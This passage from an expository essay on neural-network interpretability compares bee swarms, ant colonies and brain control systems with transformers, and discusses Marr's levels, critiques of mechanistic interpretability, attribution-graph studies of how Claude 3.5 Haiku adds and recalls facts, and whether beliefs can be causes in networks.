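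They also used a mathematical model to show why it matters which bees receive the signals. Suppose that 60 scouts support site A and 40 support site B, and that a scout signals whenever she meets a dancer for the rival site. A dancer for B can then meet 60 opponents, while a dancer for A can meet only 40. Dances for B end sooner, fewer bees join B, and A's lead grows. If scouts signalled to all dancers alike, dancers for both sites would face the same 100 possible signallers, and A would lose this advantage. In the model, a swarm whose scouts signal this way stays deadlocked between two equally good sites. If scouts signal to rivals instead, and do so often enough, the swarm settles on one of the two at random. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm is expected to choose it.

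The evidence that stop signals end dances is good but indirect. The signals cluster near the ends of dances, even long ones, which would be surprising if they merely became more common over time. But the researchers didn't prevent bees from signalling to see whether the swarm would then fail to agree, so the claim that it would fail depends on the model.

### Moving parts and fixed connections

The likeness between bees and neurons is in the pattern of their interactions, and much else about colonies, brains and networks differs.

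| | Insect colony | Brain | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one part can do alone | Walk, feed, find its way | Fire, and change its own connections | Turn a weighted sum into one number |
| What it can signal to | Animals it meets, or that later cross its trail | Mostly cells it connects to | Later parts of a fixed design |
| Whether connections last | Rarely | Mostly, but learning changes them | Yes, once training ends |
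| How success changes the parts | Natural selection and some learning | Natural selection and a great deal of learning | Training on a loss |
| Signals that reach many parts at once | Scents and sounds | Chemicals that spread widely, and perhaps a workspace | The residual stream, and perhaps a workspace |

*Liquid brains, solid brains* (Solé, Moses and Forrest, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of system. The parts of a *solid brain* stay in place and have lasting connections, while those of a *liquid brain*, such as an ant colony or an immune system, move around and have no stable connections.

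Movement can change what a simple rule achieves. *What is a liquid brain?* (University of New Mexico, 2019) describes units that have to determine which of two states is more common among them. Each unit adopts the majority state in its neighbourhood. If five black units and then four white ones were fixed in a row, and each counted itself and its immediate neighbours, the last black unit would count two blacks and one white, and the first white unit would count two whites and one black. Neither would change, so the row would stay divided. When the units move, they meet others from outside their cluster, and the group can reach agreement. A result about mobile ants therefore may not hold for a network with the same rule and fixed positions.

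The two kinds of system may also store information differently. A Hopfield network keeps its memories in its weights. In *Statistical physics of liquid brains*, Piñero and Solé (2019) observe that the stable states of liquid brains sometimes depend on the number of individuals of each kind. For example, a bee swarm's choice of site is stored in the number of scouts supporting each site rather than in lasting connections between bees.

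A transformer is solid by this definition, because its weights don't change while it runs. But attention uses those fixed weights to move information between tokens in ways that depend on the text. This makes a transformer somewhat more like a colony than older networks are. In the past-tense model, for example, every signal passes along the same connections with the same strength.

### What an ant brings that a unit doesn't

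An ant has its own brain and can find food and fight without help from the colony. Because each ant already heads for food, the double bridge is a poor example of purpose arising from parts that have none. The experiment explains what the colony adds, which is the choice between branches.

Some colonies also rely on the abilities of individual ants. Black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) can switch to a short branch that appears late, which Argentine ants can't do by scent alone. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that a black garden ant in the middle of the long branch often uses its own memory of where the nest or food is to detect that it is walking almost at right angles to its goal, and turns back. A unit in a neural network has no such memory, so comparing it with an ant overstates what it can do.

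Colonies and neural networks also improve in different ways. Natural selection favours colonies that leave more descendants, which gradually changes traits such as how readily workers respond to a scent or how fast the scent evaporates. A trail needs more ants to maintain it if its scent evaporates quickly, so evaporation rate may have evolved together with colony size. Selection doesn't correct each ant for its part in a bad decision, whereas backpropagation calculates a correction for every weight. Members of a colony can also have different interests. Worker honeybees sometimes lay their own eggs, which other workers usually eat. The units of a network have no offspring to favour, and training adjusts them all to reduce one loss.

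Even insects sometimes build under a central influence. In one species of termite, the queen gives off a scent that gets weaker with distance, and workers build where the scent is within a certain range. Bonabeau and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher put a freshly killed queen in different places. The workers built walls at a roughly constant distance around her body, but did not build around a wax model. The position of her body determined where the chamber went, although a dead queen couldn't direct the workers. A part of a network could similarly have a large effect on everything around it just by being there, as the extreme numbers in some language models seem to.

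### Neurons that start a behaviour

Brains are a weaker example of control without a controller than insect colonies are, because some parts of a brain specialise in control. The simplest candidates for such parts are *command neurons*. The idea became popular after 1964, when Cornelis Wiersma and Kazuo Ikeda reported that stimulating single nerve fibres in a crayfish could make the small paddling limbs under its abdomen beat in rhythm.

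Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss thought that biologists were using the term "command neuron" too loosely. In *The Command Neuron Concept* (1978), they proposed that a neuron should qualify only if it is active when the behaviour normally occurs, removing it abolishes the behaviour, and making it fire in its normal pattern produces the whole behaviour.

Few neurons pass the strict test, which requires a neuron to be both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. Among the best candidates are two giant neurons that run the length of a crayfish and trigger a tail flip when something hits its abdomen. In 1981 Glen Olson and Franklin Krasne argued that these neurons pass, because firing one makes the tail flip and silencing them prevents this type of escape. The Mauthner cell, which starts a fast escape turn in fish, is a less clear case. Robert Eaton and colleagues reported in 1982 that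 goldfish could still make fast escape turns after losing these cells, because other neurons can start the movement too. A neuron with a backup fails the strict test, even if it starts nearly every escape in a healthy fish. Ablating part of a language model raises the same problem, because later layers can make up for the loss.

Critics of the command neuron idea also argued that most behaviour depends on groups of neurons, none of which is necessary or sufficient alone. If so, it makes more sense to look for a command system than for a single neuron.

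Even the crayfish's giant neurons are very different from a central controller. They concentrate the decision to escape in a very small place, but they receive a narrow range of information, start one type of movement and don't compare it with alternatives. Other neurons can also suppress them, for instance while the crayfish is eating. The giant neurons are more like a function vector, which starts a task in a language model but doesn't assess whether the task is worth doing.

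### The prefrontal cortex

The *prefrontal cortex*, at the front of the brain, has a much broader role. In a common test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule is in force, and the rule changes once they have found it. Brenda Milner reported in 1963 that patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes tended to keep using the old rule despite repeated feedback that it was wrong. They could still see the colours and match the cards, so the separate skills were intact, but they could no longer switch between them.

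The same problem can appear in everyday life. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal injuries who did well on ordinary intelligence tests but badly on a simple set of shopping errands. They broke rules they had understood and left tasks unfinished. This is close to what we would expect if control were concentrated in one place, but losing a store of information that other brain areas share could also cause it.

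In an influential 2001 paper, *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the prefrontal cortex maintains patterns of activity that represent the current goal, and that these patterns favour some pathways elsewhere in the brain over others. Their main example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as "green" printed in red and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is a stronger habit than naming the colour, so people are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink match.

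Suppose, for illustration, that the reading pathway adds 3 to the answer "green" and the colour pathway adds 2 to "red", so "green" wins. If prefrontal activity for "name the ink" adds 2 to whichever answer the colour pathway supports, "red" wins by 4 to 3. This extra signal selects which pathway determines the answer, but it doesn't contain the answer itself, since it would have helped "blue" just as much if the ink had been blue.

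This is real control, more centralised than anything in an ant colony. It doesn't require a homunculus, but it leaves open what selects the goal. The gating model by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly is one attempt to explain that selection using simple parts.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys responded to combinations of things, such as a particular picture in a particular task, and that these mixed responses were useful for telling situations apart. Control can therefore be concentrated in one brain area but spread across the neurons within it, as Hinton and colleagues found for representation.

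### What a likeness can establish

People can cite animals as evidence for or against a controller in a language model. Ant colonies can choose a route with no member in charge, so such a choice doesn't require a controller. The prefrontal cortex shows that a system made entirely of neurons can still have parts that specialise in control. We can't tell from either example whether a particular network is more like the colony or the brain.

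Knowing that the prefrontal cortex helps control behaviour doesn't help researchers work out where to look for a controller in a transformer. Engineers don't set aside any part of a transformer for control, so if training gives some parts that role, they could differ from one model to the next.

Comparisons are more useful for suggesting what to look for than as evidence of how a network works. Bees that stop rival dances, groups of neurons that inhibit each other, and competing path channels in the Sokoban network all settle on one option without a central controller. Finding the same arrangement in three systems suggests that it is a good solution to a common problem, and makes it worth looking for in the parts of a language model that select between two answers. But the evidence that the Sokoban network works this way came from an experiment on its own weights, which a comparison with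 bees could not have replaced.

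## How to explain behaviour that no single part directs

When the Sokoban network represents two possible routes for the same box, the channels for those routes inhibit each other until one route wins. This explains how the network can choose a route without a separate part that makes the choice, but not why the winning route usually works. Neuroscientists often separate these two kinds of question using a scheme from the vision researcher David Marr.

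### Three levels of explanation

Marr's scheme separates what a system computes (the *computational* level), the procedure it uses (the *algorithmic* level) and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the *implementation* level). *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends the scheme for studying AI systems and illustrates it with a cash register. The scheme also fits the Sokoban network.

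| Level | Cash register | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The sum of the prices | Moves that put the boxes on the targets |
| By what procedure | Adds the last digits first and carries | Extends routes from both ends and erases blocked ones |
| In what parts | Gears or electronic circuits | 59 path channels and the weights between them |

An answer at one level leaves some freedom at the others. A cash register could add in binary instead of decimal, and either gears or silicon could carry out the procedure. But the levels also limit each other. Leela has 15 layers, so it can't pick a move in a single pass using a procedure that takes a hundred sequential steps.

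A central controller is one possible way for a network's parts to carry out a procedure. To choose the route with the most activity, a network could use a separate unit that compares two routes, or the routes could inhibit each other, as they do in the Sokoban network. The procedure and the result are much the same either way. Showing that there is no controller therefore doesn't by itself explain anything the network does. We still have to explain where the activity comes from and why more of it tends to mark a usable route.

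He et al. want every study to state which level its main claim is about. "The model writes grammatical sentences" is about what the model computes. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb" is about the procedure, and "these units encode whether the subject is plural" is about the parts. People arguing about controllers often mix these levels. Someone who says that a model pursues a goal could be right about what its behaviour achieves, even if it has no executive among its parts.

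### Whether a trained network has a short explanation

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubt that anyone can describe the inside of a trained network briefly. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. According to Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Lillicrap and Kording hold that people understand a network only if they can compress the account of it into something a person can take in, such as a textbook, because nobody can think about 100 trillion synapses at once.

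A network can be described briefly by its architecture, training objective and learning rule, with everything else treated as a result of these. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses this proposal and points out that the training data is hard to compress. It raises the question of whether an account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs.

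A description of a network's training explains how it came to work, but isn't enough to explain how it works now. In the chain of two weights from the discussion of backpropagation, the same architecture, objective and data led to weights of about 0.94 and 2.14 from one starting point, and about 4 and 0.5 from another. Adding 1 to the second weight then raises the output by 0.94 in the first network and by 4 in the second, so predicting the effect requires knowing the actual weights.

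In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against trying to explain networks from their parts. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, usually by finding their features and the *circuits* that connect them. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation people can work with has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of at least a billion to one. If a description that short captured what the model does, they say, the model probably didn't need to be so large.

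This is a good argument against expecting a short summary of a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining one thing the model does. Thompson points out that a scientific explanation answers a question about a particular phenomenon, such as why a pendulum swings, rather than explaining a whole object. A procedure can also be short even if it uses a lot of knowledge. For example, "find the state, then find its capital" is one sentence, but giving the capitals of all fifty states requires a list.

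Hendrycks and Hiscott also worry that short explanations leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems without tracing every molecule. For neural networks, this means looking for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to characteristics such as honesty.

Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis show that this can work. But the objection about rare cases applies at least as strongly here, since a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit. The comparison with weather also has a weakness. Temperature and pressure are useful averages because nitrogen molecules are interchangeable, whereas replacing one of a network's features with another can change the answer.

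Last, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the returns from the whole field have been "roughly nonexistent". Google DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including that the autoencoders performed worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent. In an earlier study, DeepMind researchers had spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The units they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so those units were only part of the explanation. "Roughly nonexistent" seems too harsh, because Wang and colleagues, also in 2025, used a sparse autoencoder to find the toxic persona feature, and subtracting it improved the models' behaviour. The complaint about partial explanations that stop working in slightly different conditions is harder to answer.

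### Explaining a chip from its transistors

More data won't necessarily help explain a system's behaviour. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers already understand this chip completely, so the results could be checked against a known answer. A simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

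In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran three video games, including Donkey Kong, on a simulated chip and disabled its transistors one at a time. Without certain transistors, one game failed and the other two still ran. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and a game fails if its program depends on them, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs isn't specialised for Donkey Kong. The other methods the researchers tried also found patterns in the data, but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

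The 6502 processor has something like a controller, because its control circuits read each instruction and switch on the other circuits needed to carry it out. The analyses didn't uncover this organisation, so if researchers use similar methods on a neural network and find no controller, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't have one.

Engineers understand the chip because they can describe it in terms of larger components, such as adders and registers, which are much simpler than a game but more meaningful than a transistor. Researchers who look for features in a language model hope to find components of a similarly useful size.

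### Tracing how a model adds

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to find the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers train a second network to stand in for the model's perceptrons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token. Many of the features respond to something a person can recognise.

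For a single prompt, they then draw an *attribution graph*, in which each node is an active feature, a word of the prompt or a possible output. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. If one feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activity of 1 and a weight of −0.4, they contribute 1 and −0.4 to the next feature, for a total of 0.6. (The numbers are illustrative.) The researchers drop the weakest nodes and connections and group similar features by hand. The result is a hypothesis, which they test by changing the same features in the original model.

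For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

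The two paths that the model uses to add 36 and 59, one for the rough size of the total and one for its last digit, can settle on an answer by adding up their support. Suppose the size path adds 4 to the score of every number in the nineties and 1 to every number in the eighties, while the last-digit path adds 3 to every number that ends in 5. (These scores are illustrative too.)

| Possible answer | Size path | Last-digit path | Total |
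|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 98 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Neither path picks out the answer by itself, but 95 has the highest total because it is the only number in the table that gets the full score from both.

The last-digit path depends on features that work like entries in an addition table. One of them responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this intermediate step. Like a unit, a feature switches on only if its total input passes a threshold. Suppose a feature took its input directly from the two numbers and had to respond whenever they add up to 5. It would have to switch on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Let $f$ be the input from the first number, $g$ the input from the second and $T$ the threshold:

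$$f(1) + g(4) > T, \qquad f(2) + g(3) > T$$

Adding the two lines and regrouping the terms gives

$$\big(f(1) + g(3)\big) + \big(f(2) + g(4)\big) > 2T$$

At least one of the two brackets must therefore be greater than $T$, so the feature would also wrongly switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs of inputs and then combining the results.

To test the account, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the total and added 9 to itself for the last digit. In the table, this moves the 3 points from 95 to 98. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for a number ending in 9 are suppressed, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into two paths, but not a simple rule for what the last-digit path does when features are suppressed.

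The same table entry also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's year is its volume number plus 1959, so the right answer is 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The model's explanation, that it added the ones and carried the 1, describes how the cash register adds, not the procedure in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

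Calling this a lie would be premature. He and colleagues observe that research on AI deception has concentrated on which parts are involved and neglected what should count as deception. If lying requires the model to represent the truth and say something else, researchers would have to show that it represents its actual method in a form it could report, and nothing in the graph suggests that it does.

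### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even for these prompts the graphs show only a small fraction of what the model does.

The stand-in network is also an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested a stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the model got right without being very confident. The stand-in chose the same next token as the model half the time. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of about 22 per cent, on a normalised scale, in reproducing the perceptrons' output. When the researchers draw a graph, they add back whatever the stand-in missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. In one case, the model refused a garbled request for software that steals passwords.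 Almost every node on the words of the request was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs take the model's attention as given. They show what information moved between tokens, but not why the attention heads selected it. In one example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to the letter B, but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap in any search for a controller, because attention is one of the main places where a transformer selects information.

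Even a stand-in model that gives the same result as the original might reach it by a different procedure. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more over the following layers. Researchers therefore still need to test even a convincing graph with an experiment on the original model.

Later work has reduced some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention by splitting a head's score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. The Jacobian lens of 2026 doesn't need a stand-in network, but it finds only contents tied to words.

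In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler by training small language models in which most weights were zero, so each unit had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were easier to understand, but making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Larger models reduced this trade-off, though the researchers struggled to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. There is therefore still some support for Hendrycks and Hiscott's suspicion that capable models are hard to explain briefly, at least as a whole.

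### Whether beliefs can still be causes

People often explain behaviour by beliefs. Someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, and it seems natural to say that a model answered "Austin" because it believed Dallas is in Texas. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that a network may contain nothing for such an explanation to refer to.

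They start from what everyday psychology assumes about beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* quotes their description of beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in behaviour. In their example, Alice believes that she can send email from her office and that she can meet her research assistant there, and she wants to do both. According to common sense, she could have gone to the office because of the first belief, while the second had no effect on this occasion.

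Ramsey and colleagues then describe a small network trained to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", are true. It stores everything it has learned in the same weights. A second network, trained on the same statements and one more, has different weights throughout. No weight or group of weights stores just one statement, so it seems to make no sense to ask which stored statement caused a given answer. They conclude that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense. The view that beliefs don't exist is called *eliminativism*.

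The conclusion is conditional, and Stich later restated it as a claim about certain sorts of connectionist model. Some philosophers reject the first step because they think people who talk about beliefs in everyday life aren't claiming anything about how a brain stores them. Dennett, for example, held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it will do. This makes belief a matter of what the system computes, so a discovery about storage couldn't show that the system has no beliefs. But it also gives up much of what was interesting about Alice, because we can predict that she will go to the office without knowing which belief made her go. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) complicate the first step further in *What is folk psychology?*, where they argue that the term "folk psychology", used for the supposed theory that eliminativists call false, is ambiguous.

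Another reply is that the statements may share their weights, but when the network uses one of them, a distinct pattern of activity could represent it and cause the answer. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them, whereas a pattern of activity soon disappears.

Experiments that change single concepts support this second reply, at least for information the model is using. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient in late pregnancy with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what else to ask her about. It suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, along with weaker evidence of other diagnoses such as gallbladder disease. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model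 suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits gallbladder disease. The model seems to have first suggested visual disturbances because it represented preeclampsia as the likely diagnosis.

The experiments can distinguish a representation that causes an answer from one that is merely present, as in Alice's case. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments with a Spanish passage, the J-space contained "Spanish" both when the model named the language and when it continued the text, but only naming the language depended on that representation.

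A distributed code therefore doesn't rule out separate causes, because patterns over the same units can still have separate effects. This answers only part of the argument. The "Texas" features represent Texas, not the statement that Dallas is in Texas, and a belief is about a statement. Nor do these experiments show that the weights contain a separate stored item that lasts from one conversation to the next. Attempts to edit single facts haven't settled this, since editing one part of the model can change its answer even if the fact isn't normally stored there. The evidence is consistent with saying that the model answered "Austin" because it represented the state as Texas, but no one has shown that it did so because it believed that Dallas is in Texas.

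### What a good explanation has to do

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field needs philosophers' help to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. One concept that needs clarifying is "good explanation", because feeling that we understand something is a poor guide to whether we do. Thompson warns that people can find a false explanation satisfying and a true one unsatisfying. For example, the schoolbook method of adding 36 and 59 is a simple and familiar explanation, but it does not describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds them.

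A better test is whether the explanation predicts cases it wasn't built from. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they sometimes misidentified features when they had only text examples to go on. For instance, they took the feature for 6 and 9 to be one for totals that end in 5. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the second fits 37 + 58, where the total ends in 5 and neither number ends in 6 or 9, so researchers can use that problem to check which is right. They can also try a method on a system whose workings they already know. Jonas and Kording did this with their chip, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* takes the same approach to attribution graphs.

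An explanation should also correctly predict what happens when researchers change the parts it names. The account of the journal citation did this, but the account of the last digit did so only partly. A part that matters may still seem unimportant when researchers remove it, if later layers compensate for the loss.

The explanation also has to make clear whether it describes the model's behaviour or its parts. "The model prefers outcome A to outcome B" can accurately describe the model's choices even if no part of it compares A with B, so evidence about the choices doesn't support a claim about the parts.

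Finally, no part of the explanation can have the ability being explained. If a model refuses dangerous requests because a "refusal feature" recognises danger, the recognition still needs explaining. The account of 36 + 59 avoids this problem. One feature responds to a 6 and a 9, another to a rough size, and none of the features that feed into the answer can add two-digit numbers by itself.
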